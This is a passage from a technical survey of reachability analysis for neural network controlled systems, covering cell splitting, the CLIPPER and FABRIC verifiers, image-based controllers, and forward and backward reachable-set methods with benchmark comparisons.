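Cutting each of n state variables into k pieces gives kⁿ cells. Ten pieces per variable make 100 cells for the pendulum, a million for a system with six variables and a trillion for one with 12. The cells are independent, so a graphics processor can handle many at once, but this only reduces the runtime by a constant factor. Everett and colleagues therefore recommend splitting for initial sets that are large but have few dimensions. In their tests, the runtime grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of cells.

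Rober and How used splitting as a baseline for CARV. To prove their ground robot safe with concrete boxes alone, they had to split the initial set into 6 × 6 × 18 = 648 cells. Over 52 steps, this required 33,696 box calculations, which used all 32 GB of the computer's memory and took almost 60 times as long as CARV. That time excludes the trial and error they needed to find a workable grid. The resulting sets were fairly tight, and the proof still held when they added 0.11 to each obstacle's radius, compared with 0.20 or more for CARV.

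Longer horizons also require more cells. After ten steps of the 45° rotation, concrete analysis of the whole square gives a half-width of 32, while the exact value is 1. If each variable is split into k pieces, each cell's box starts k times smaller but still grows by a factor of 32, so the union has a half-width of 1 + 31/k. Getting within 10% of the exact value takes 310 pieces per variable, or 96,100 cells. Each further step multiplies the growth by √2, so the number of cells must roughly double to keep the same precision.

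### Choosing where and when to cut

A uniform grid wastes computation by splitting cells whose bounds are already tight enough. Everett and colleagues therefore also tried a greedy method. It simulates random trajectories to estimate the true reachable sets, finds the cell whose computed set extends farthest beyond the samples, and cuts that cell in two. A cell whose sets stay within the range of the samples at every step needs no more cuts. The samples only guide which cell to split, so they can't make the result unsound.

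Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, also choose when to split a cell. They prove a bound on the width of the boxes that depends on how fast the closed loop expands within the cell, how wide the cell was at the start, and how loose the bounds on the network are. Their algorithm follows a cell through part of a control interval, measures how much it has grown, and extrapolates its width to the end of the interval. If the predicted width exceeds a limit, the algorithm goes back to the start of the interval and splits the cell.

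Network bounds that hold over a cell also hold over each of its pieces, so some cuts need no new analysis of the network. The user sets how many levels of cuts get new network bounds, and deeper pieces reuse the bounds of the cell they came from. On one benchmark, the method was 33% more accurate than the best existing splitting method and took a quarter of the time. *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2023) also uses a coarse grid for the network and a finer one for the plant, but it rebuilds both grids at every time step.

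### Grid cells and unrolling for image-based controllers

Another way to use cells is to fix one grid over the state space and store each reachable set as a list of grid cells. Such a list can approximate a set of any shape, so it preserves the dependence between state variables to within the width of a cell. If the dynamics do not change over time, the analysis also needs to compute only once which cells can be reached from each cell. The drawback is that every stored set must be rounded outwards to whole cells.

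Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, combined this approach with unrolling for controllers that take camera images as input. Nobody can write down the set of images a real camera might produce from a given position, so Cai and colleagues replaced the camera with a generative network, trained to produce an image from the system's state and a few extra variables for conditions such as lighting and scenery. The generator and controller together form one large network from states to controls. A proof about this combined system covers only images the generator can produce.

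The existing method bounded the controls for each cell, applied the dynamics separately, and rounded the result to grid cells after every step. Treating the controls and dynamics separately lost the dependence between state and control within a step, and the rounding added error between steps. Cai and colleagues kept this dependence by analysing the network and the dynamics together, and rounded only after unrolling two or three steps.

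Their first test was an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway. Its state is the distance from the centre line and the heading error, on a grid of 128 × 128 cells. Alpha-beta-CROWN, a leading network verifier, failed here because its first rough bounds on the steering angle went beyond 90°, where the tangent in the dynamics is infinite. Cai and colleagues used exact star sets instead. From a large initial set, all three methods converged to a set of cells that the aircraft never leaves:

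| Method | Cells reachable from one cell after two steps | Cells in the final set |
|---|---|---|
| Existing method | 55 | 661 |
| Network and dynamics together, one step | 40 | 383 |
| Network and dynamics together, two steps | 25 | 240 |

With cells twice as long and twice as wide, only the two-step method could still prove that the aircraft stays on the taxiway. But unrolling the second step raised the total computing time from 51 to 3,955 machine-hours.

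The second test was an emergency braking system that has to stop a car before it hits a stationary vehicle. The grid has 100 × 100 cells, each covering 0.6 m of distance and 0.3 m/s of speed. Simulations starting in 3,463 of the cells ended in collisions. Of the other 6,537 cells, the one-step method proved none safe, the two-step method proved 384 safe, and the three-step method proved 2,669 safe, leaving 3,868 undecided.

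The one-step method failed even for a car that was almost 60 m from the obstacle and barely moving. In the slowest row of the grid, a car covers at most 0.015 m in a 0.05-second control step. States close to the edge of a cell still cross into the next one, and the rounding then treats that whole cell as reachable. Repeating this makes the car appear to advance 0.6 m every step, or 12 m/s, until it reaches the obstacle. Smaller cells would reduce this false speed but require many more network queries.

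Running the controller less often helped for the same reason, because the analysis then rounds fewer times per second and the car moves farther between roundings. The three-step method left 38.7% of all cells undecided at 20 updates per second, 7.4% at 10, and 3.5% at five. The slower controllers braked slightly worse, with 1.7% more cells leading to a simulated collision at 10 updates per second and 4.4% more at five. Choosing a controller by its share of proved cells would therefore favor the one that brakes worst.

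### CLIPPER: splitting anywhere in the unrolled loop

CLIPPER, which Akinwande and colleagues presented in 2026, combines splitting with linear bounds on the unrolled system. It uses branch and bound, like a MILP solver, and can split the initial set, the states at later steps, and the inputs of individual neurons.

In CLIPPER's unrolled graph, the copy of the closed loop for step t takes the state x(t) and a disturbance ε(t) and computes

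x(t+1) = x(t) + δ (F(x(t)) + B u(t) + ε(t)),

where δ is the length of the time step, F contains the plant's own dynamics, and B determines which state variables the control u(t) affects.

This graph represents the plant's nonlinear functions as relaxed enclosures, each with one plane below the function and one above. A single plane fits poorly if the function curves a lot. For x² between −1 and 1, the best upper line is the constant 1, which is 1 too high at x = 0. Cutting the interval at 0 gives upper lines of −x on the left and x on the right, which reduces the largest error to 0.25. Akinwande and colleagues prove that cutting an enclosure along a grid line never loosens the bounds, even if both halves keep the old slopes.

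CLIPPER repeats the following steps until no subproblems remain:

1. It takes a subproblem, which consists of ranges for the inputs and for any states or neurons that it has already split, and computes linear bounds.
2. If the bounds prove the property, it discards the subproblem. If it finds a real trajectory that violates the property, it stops.
3. Otherwise, it scores the possible splits, carries out the one with the highest score, and returns the two halves to the list.

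Splitting a state variable at some step narrows the controller's input range and every enclosure that uses the variable. At step 0, this is the same as splitting the initial set. The cut normally falls on a grid line of the enclosures. When it doesn't, CLIPPER widens each half to the nearest grid line. The halves then overlap, so CLIPPER repeats some work but loses no trajectories.

Splitting a ReLU's input at zero makes the unit linear in each half. Ordinary linear bounds treat each neuron separately, so they can't use the split condition, such as the input being negative. Beta-CROWN adds this condition to the backward pass with an adjustable multiplier, and any nonnegative multiplier gives a valid bound.

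To compare such different splits, CLIPPER calculates how sensitive the final bound is to each node in the graph and picks the node with the highest sensitivity. In the competition benchmarks below, that node was never a neuron. The car's controller has 500 neurons, but only seven were unstable in the first concrete pass, and most of the error came from the plant.

### Why each cell needs its own concrete pass

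CLIPPER computes concrete boxes by default and uses symbolic analysis only for steps where the check fails. The concrete pass also supplies the ranges for the symbolic relaxations.

Suppose CLIPPER now splits the box at step 5 into two cells. A relaxation of the plant over the left cell is guaranteed to be valid only in that cell, so every bound that builds on it covers only trajectories that pass through the left cell. The two cells therefore need separate relaxations from step 5 onwards. The old boxes from step 6 onwards would still be valid ranges for both cells, but they are wider than necessary because they contain the successors of the whole box. CLIPPER therefore restarts the concrete pass from each cell and uses the smaller boxes that result.

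In the moving-mass example, splitting the initial set tightens the bound on the second ReLU. When the concrete pass starts from the full initial set, this ReLU has an input range of [−2, 1], and its upper bound at an input of 0 is 0.67. If we split the set of starting positions in half and run a new pass for each cell, the input ranges are [−2, 0.5] and [−1.5, 0.5], and the larger upper bound at 0 is 0.4.

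Interior splits made a measurable but modest difference. Akinwande and colleagues ran CLIPPER until it had 96 cells, once with splits of the initial set only and once with splits at any step:

| Benchmark | Splits allowed | Time (s) | Volume of the last set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | initial set only | 86.1 | 7.39 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Car | any step | 107.9 | 5.40 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Attitude control | initial set only | 2,272 | 4.53 × 10⁻⁷ |
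| Attitude control | any step | 2,619 | 2.71 × 10⁻⁷ |

Splitting at any step made the sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller by volume, but the runs took 15 to 25% longer. In four and six dimensions, that reduction in volume shortens each side of the box by about 8%.

### How CLIPPER compares with other tools

Akinwande and colleagues tested six tools on discretised versions of the 12 instances from the 2025 ARCH-COMP competition. CLIPPER solved ten, CORA eight and immrax seven. OvertPoly, OVERTVerify and CROWN-Reach solved four each. CROWN-Reach combines linear bounds on the network with Taylor models of the plant.

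These totals include four instances whose specifications are false. For those, "solved" means only that the tool computed reachable sets. Of the other eight instances, CLIPPER proved six and CORA proved five. The times below are in seconds.

| Instance | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax | OvertPoly | OVERTVerify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 | 60.4 | 10.0 | 12.0 | 111 |
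| TORA 1 | 4 | 20 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 6.1 | 562 | 984 |
| Car (Unicycle) | 4 | 50 | 79.1 | 13.3 | not proved | 3,941 | 16,348 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 | not proved | 20.0 | unsupported | unsupported |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | 30 | 865 | 265 | not proved | unsupported | unsupported |
| Navigation 2 | 4 | 30 | 105.5 | 7.4 | not proved | unsupported | unsupported |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | not proved | not proved | not proved | unsupported | unsupported |
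| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | not proved | not proved | not proved | unsupported | unsupported |

CROWN-Reach proved only attitude control, in 2.4 seconds.

CLIPPER improves most clearly on the MILP tools. It was 50 times faster than OvertPoly on the car and about 800 times faster on TORA 1, though some of the speedup comes from the graphics processor. It also accepts any activation function that can be bounded by linear functions. The MILP tools work only with ReLU controllers, which rules out seven of the 12 instances, and the 12-variable airplane model was too large for them.

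CORA remains the stronger tool in some respects. Its final set was the smallest on six instances and CLIPPER's on two, and CORA was faster on the car and both navigation problems. Akinwande and colleagues attribute this to CLIPPER's use of boxes. In all three problems, a vehicle turns, which rotates the set of possible positions, so the wrapping effect enlarges boxes more than CORA's zonotopes. CLIPPER compensates with more splits, which take time. However, CORA failed on attitude control and the airplane, two of the larger systems, and Akinwande and colleagues think its representation requires too much computation as the state and the network grow.

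They do not explain why every tool failed on the quadrotor and the docking problem. The quadrotor starts with uncertainty of 0.8 in each of six variables, and its altitude must end in a band only 0.12 wide. Splitting each range into eight pieces would already make 262,144 cells.

The docking problem is difficult even though it has linear dynamics and only four state variables. One possible reason is the spacecraft's speed limit, which falls as it approaches its target. Over the initial set, the highest speed is 0.396 m/s and the lowest limit is 0.403 m/s. With such a thin margin, even slightly overestimating the reachable sets in the first few steps could make the spacecraft appear to break the limit. One of the two specifications may also be false, since sampling can miss rare violations.

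### The undecided braking cells

Akinwande and colleagues also reexamined the 3,868 braking cells that Cai and colleagues had left undecided, and proved 1,116 of them safe in 120 GPU-hours. Of these, 1,105 can be proved safe by a calculation that ignores the network. The model slows the car a little at every step, so from these cells the car stops in time even if the controller never brakes.

Concrete analysis could prove 44 cells and symbolic analysis could prove nine, and some of these are also among the 1,105. Therefore, at most 11 of the new proofs depended on analysing the controller. Akinwande and colleagues expect to need neuron splits for the remaining 2,752 cells, but CLIPPER's scoring rule has not chosen a neuron split on any system they report.

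## Working backward from a target or unsafe set

Reachability analysis can also work backward from a target set. The t-step backward reachable set of a target contains every state that the controller leads into the target after exactly t steps. If the target is an obstacle, the system avoids it for T steps when no starting state lies in the obstacle or in its backward reachable sets for steps 1 to T. If the target is a goal, the system reaches it from every state in these sets.

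Working backward helps most when trajectories split. In *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, Rober, Katz and colleagues (2022) trained a network to steer a robot around a square obstacle. The robot passes above the obstacle from some starting points and below it from others. A forward box that contains both routes also contains the obstacle between them, so forward analysis could not prove safety. Splitting the starting set would help only if the cut fell exactly along the line where the network switches routes. The backward sets stayed close to the obstacle and did not touch the starting set, which proved the robot safe. The backward run took 2.0 seconds, and the failed forward run took 0.5 seconds.

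### Why a network cannot simply run in reverse

Without a neural network, switching from forward to backward analysis is often a simple change of variables. A ReLU network is much harder to reverse because it discards information. A ReLU outputs 0 for every input of 0 or less, so the set of inputs that could have produced a 0 is unbounded. Many weight matrices also have no inverse because they map different inputs to the same output.

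The usual solution is to keep the forward description of the network and search for the current state. For each state variable xᵢ, a solver finds the smallest and largest values that satisfy

x′ = f(x, c(x)) and x′ ∈ target.

These values form a box around the one-step backward reachable set. The encodings are the same as in forward analysis, but the known set constrains the next state instead of the current one.

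This is circular, because bounding the network or a sine requires a range for x, which the solver is trying to find. Rober and colleagues therefore ignore the network at first and compute a box around the backreachable set, the states from which some allowed control would lead to the target. They then bound the network over this box and solve again. They call the states that the network does lead to the target the backprojection set. The method also needs limits on the states, since an object moving fast enough could reach the target from very far away.

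### Concrete and symbolic steps backward

Concrete backward analysis computes a box around the states that can reach the target in one step, then uses that box as the target for the step before. The box usually contains some states that miss the original target, and the next computation counts them as reaching it. Symbolic analysis keeps the intermediate states as linked variables, as in forward analysis, and requires the last state to lie in the original target.

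The moving mass from earlier has position x₁ and velocity x₂, which update as x₁′ = x₁ + x₂ and x₂′ = x₂ − max(x₁ + x₂, 0). Its starting position is between 0 and 1, and its starting velocity is between −1 and 0. The unsafe set is all positions of at least 0.5 at step 2, and we assume both variables always stay between −2 and 2.

- **Concrete:** An unsafe trajectory needs x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0.5 at step 1. The smallest box around these states runs from −1.5 to 2 in both variables. It includes (0, 0), although a mass at rest there never moves. The next box back runs from −2 to 1.5 in position and from −1.5 to 2 in velocity. It contains the entire initial set, so the proof fails.
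- **Symbolic:** The position at step 2 is never greater than the initial velocity. An unsafe trajectory must therefore start with a velocity of at least 0.5, but the initial velocity is at most 0, which proves safety.

### What linking the steps gained

*Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Everett and How, 2022) measured this effect on a double integrator. Its concrete algorithm, BReach-LP, solves a linear program for each side of each box. ReBReach-LP then recomputes the boxes with the later steps linked, which cut the error by 88% and took 2.5 times as long.

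The later paper by Rober and colleagues adds HyBReach-LP, which links the steps when it first computes each box. Despite its name, it is not a hybrid-symbolic method. The table shows their results with a faster solver setup. The error is the relative excess area of the last box.

| Algorithm | Steps linked | Runtime (s) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| BReach-LP | no | 0.855 | 24.5 |
| HyBReach-LP | yes | 0.838 | 4.68 |
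| ReBReach-LP | yes, in a second pass | 1.425 | 2.97 |

ReBReach-LP is tighter than HyBReach-LP because its second pass bounds the network over the boxes from the first pass, which are smaller than the backreachable sets.

Some error remained even when Rober and colleagues split each backreachable set into 100 × 100 cells. They found trajectories of the relaxed system that pass through every box but not through the true backward sets. This is probably because the algorithm splits only the step it is computing, while the network bounds for later steps must hold over whole boxes.

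For nonlinear plants, Rober and colleagues use OVERT's MILP encoding. The basic version, BReach-MILP, is concrete, and they used it to prove that a nonlinear version of the robot is safe for nine steps.

Rober and colleagues also tested a hybrid-symbolic version on a different target, with a symbolic query after every third concrete step. The symbolic boxes were tighter than the concrete ones, although both became looser at steps further back in time, partly because the true sets became less rectangular. They plotted the boxes against whichever of 50,000 sampled states reached the target but did not report the boxes' areas, so the experiment does not establish how much tighter the symbolic boxes were.

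The backward sets also revealed a flaw in the robot's controller. The sets extended to the right of the obstacle, where the robot should have been driving away from it. The network represents headings as angles from 0 to 2π, and both endpoints point right. It outputs an angle near 0 just above the horizontal axis and an angle near 2π just below it. Because a ReLU network is continuous, it must output π somewhere in between, which sends the robot left into the obstacle. With angles from −π to π, the flaw would have been on the side where the robot starts.

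### Refining the domain

A smaller domain gives tighter bounds on the network, which give a smaller backward set. *DRIP* (Everett, Bunel and Omidshafiei, 2022) repeats this refinement, using each computed set as the domain for the next calculation. It also stores the sets as polytopes instead of boxes, which preserves some dependence between state variables. On the double integrator, DRIP reduced the error 371-fold compared with BReach-LP at a similar runtime of about 0.3 seconds. However, the number of polytope faces can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

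DRIP also proved a linear ground robot safe for all future steps. After 15 rounds of refinement, the one-step backward set lay entirely inside the obstacle, so the robot can hit the obstacle only if it starts there. Rober and colleagues used the same argument for a quadrotor with six state variables. That proof took 28 seconds with their guided cell-splitting method and 1,365 seconds with a uniform grid.

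For linear plants with ReLU controllers, *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2023) uses hybrid zonotopes to represent all pairs of states and controls without approximation. It then keeps only the pairs whose next state lies in the target, which gives the exact one-step backward set. That set can serve as the target for the step before. The set's description grows linearly with the number of steps, and a safety check requires solving a MILP, as in forward analysis.

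### Safety and goals need opposite approximations

A safety proof needs an overapproximated backward set. If the computed set left out a state that leads to the obstacle, the system could start there and crash despite the proof. A goal proof needs an underapproximated set, which contains only states that reach the goal but may omit some of them.

With disturbances, even the exact backward sets for safety and goal proofs differ. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* distinguishes states that *may* reach a target under some disturbance from states that *must* reach it under every disturbance. Safety proofs need an overapproximation of the "may" set, and goal proofs need an underapproximation of the "must" set. An earlier outline, *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026), defined only the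 "must" set. Under that definition, a state that hits the obstacle under some disturbances but not others is outside the obstacle's backward set.

When concretising a backward set, the box must enclose the set for safety, which makes the target for the next query too large, but fit inside it for a goal, which makes the next target too small. In the 45° rotation example, the largest upright square inside the rotated target has a half-width 1/√2 times the original. After ten concrete steps, a goal with a half-width of 1 shrinks to 0.03, while the enclosing box for an obstacle of the same size grows to 32. A ten-step symbolic query with exact bounds finds the exact half-width, which is 1 in both cases.

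### Finding states that must reach the goal

In *BURNS*, Sidrane and Tumova (2026) build underapproximated sets for nonlinear plants. They sample states until they find one that reaches the goal in t steps, then use a MILP to find the smallest box centred on it that contains a state that might miss the goal. Every state strictly inside that box therefore reaches the goal.

The MILP uses OVERT's overapproximated dynamics, which is valid because the approximation always includes the true next state. The extra next states can only make more starting states appear to miss the goal, so a looser approximation gives smaller boxes but doesn't lead to false proofs.

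Each query links all the steps to the original goal, so the method is fully symbolic. Sidrane and Tumova tested it for seven steps on a robot moving in a plane. With 25 boxes per step, the run took 13.2 minutes, and the boxes covered 96% of the true set one step back and 80% seven steps back. With five boxes per step, it took 3.1 minutes, but the boxes covered only 34% at both one and seven steps back. The last step took more than half of the solving time, and *BURNS* suggests hybrid-symbolic analysis for longer horizons.

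The final check is whether the boxes from all the steps together cover the starting set. If they do, every starting state reaches the goal. Different starting states can reach it at different steps, which the usual forward check does not allow.

*Goal-Reaching Control Synthesis for Neural Network Control Systems via Backward Reachability* (Zhang, Winn and colleagues, 2025) also underapproximates backward sets for nonlinear plants, representing them as unions of constrained zonotopes. It then uses these sets to compute control sequences that reach the goal.

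### FABRIC: meeting in the middle

FABRIC splits a horizon of T steps into F forward steps from the initial set and B backward steps from the target:

- **Safety:** The forward sets must not touch the unsafe set at any step up to F. The forward set at step F must also not touch any of the overapproximated backward sets for up to B steps.
- **Goal:** The forward set at step F must lie inside the underapproximated B-step backward set of the goal.

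Splitting the horizon reduces wrapping because errors build up over fewer steps on each side. For example, suppose a square with a half-width of 1 is rotated by 45° ten times, and an unsafe square of the same size is centred on the x₁ axis at distance d from the origin. The system is safe at step 10 if d is greater than 2. Concrete forward analysis gives a box with a half-width of 32, so it can prove safety only if d is greater than 33. With six forward steps and four backward steps, the half-widths are 8 and 4, so d only has to be greater than 12.

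FABRIC overapproximates backward sets with an algorithm called DRiPy, which extends DRIP's refinement to nonlinear plants. DRiPy uses OvertPoly's encoding to solve for a box, then rebuilds the polyhedral enclosures over that box. It repeats this until a pass shrinks the volume by no more than a chosen amount. DRiPy can work concretely, or symbolically by linking several time steps in one MILP. A hybrid version first computes concrete boxes, then uses them as the domains for the symbolic query.

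The researchers compared DRiPy with the nonlinear method of Rober and colleagues on five symbolic backward steps. These are the runtimes and final volumes for the medium-sized networks:

| Benchmark | Earlier method | DRiPy, no refinement | DRiPy, with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 1.1 s, 0.139 | 2.6 s, 0.157 | 5.2 s, 0.041 |
| Car | 4,981 s, 1,700 | 55 s, 151 | 125 s, 42 |
| Attitude control | 1,903 s, 373,000 | 91 s, 25,700 | 1,060 s, 125 |

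The earlier method often hit the time limit for individual queries on the car and attitude benchmarks, which loosened its boxes and increased their volumes.

To underapproximate a backward set, FABRIC starts from the overapproximated box and looks for a smaller box inside it. It accepts a candidate only if an overapproximated forward run from that box ends entirely inside the target. It has three ways of finding candidates:

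- **SHARP** shrinks the box towards its centre, using a line search to find how much to shrink it.
- **CRISP** samples states from the box, keeps those that reach the target, and fits a large box inside their convex hull.
- **CLEAN** uses a MILP to find a large box that contains none of the sampled states that miss the target. This is meant for irregular sets, such as those with holes.

If a candidate set from CRISP or CLEAN fails the forward check, the algorithm searches again inside that set. The forward check can be concrete or symbolic, so that choice also affects these sets.

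On TORA with the medium network, *BURNS* found a box 1.7 times as large as CRISP's, but took 33 seconds, while CRISP took 9. On the car, *BURNS* found no box with nonzero volume, while CRISP found one in 117 seconds. On attitude control, *BURNS* had trouble finding starting states that reach the goal, even with up to 50 million samples. FABRIC samples from the overapproximated box instead of the whole domain, so more of its samples are useful.

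The last experiment compared the whole strategy with forward analysis alone, again with medium-sized networks. Times are in seconds.

| Benchmark | Forward + backward steps | Forward only | FABRIC, goal | FABRIC, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 15 + 5 | 2.2 | 10.1 | 6.6 |
| Car | 47 + 3 | 1,158 | 261 | 260 |
| Attitude control | 8 + 2 | 5,823 | 7,350 | 3,459 |

A single forward run checks both properties, but FABRIC needs a separate backward analysis for each. With its two times added together, FABRIC was 2.2 times faster on the car and 1.9 times slower on attitude control. With the largest car network, it was 3.7 times faster.

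The speedup on the car is surprising, since only three of the 50 steps are computed backward. FABRIC covered the other 47 with four symbolic blocks of ten steps and one of seven. If the forward-only run used five blocks of ten, as OvertPoly did in its car test, much of the gain may come from shortening the last block. That block starts from the box left after four restarts, and solving time can grow exponentially with a block's length. A forward-only run that split the last ten steps into blocks of seven and three would show how much of the gain comes from working backward.
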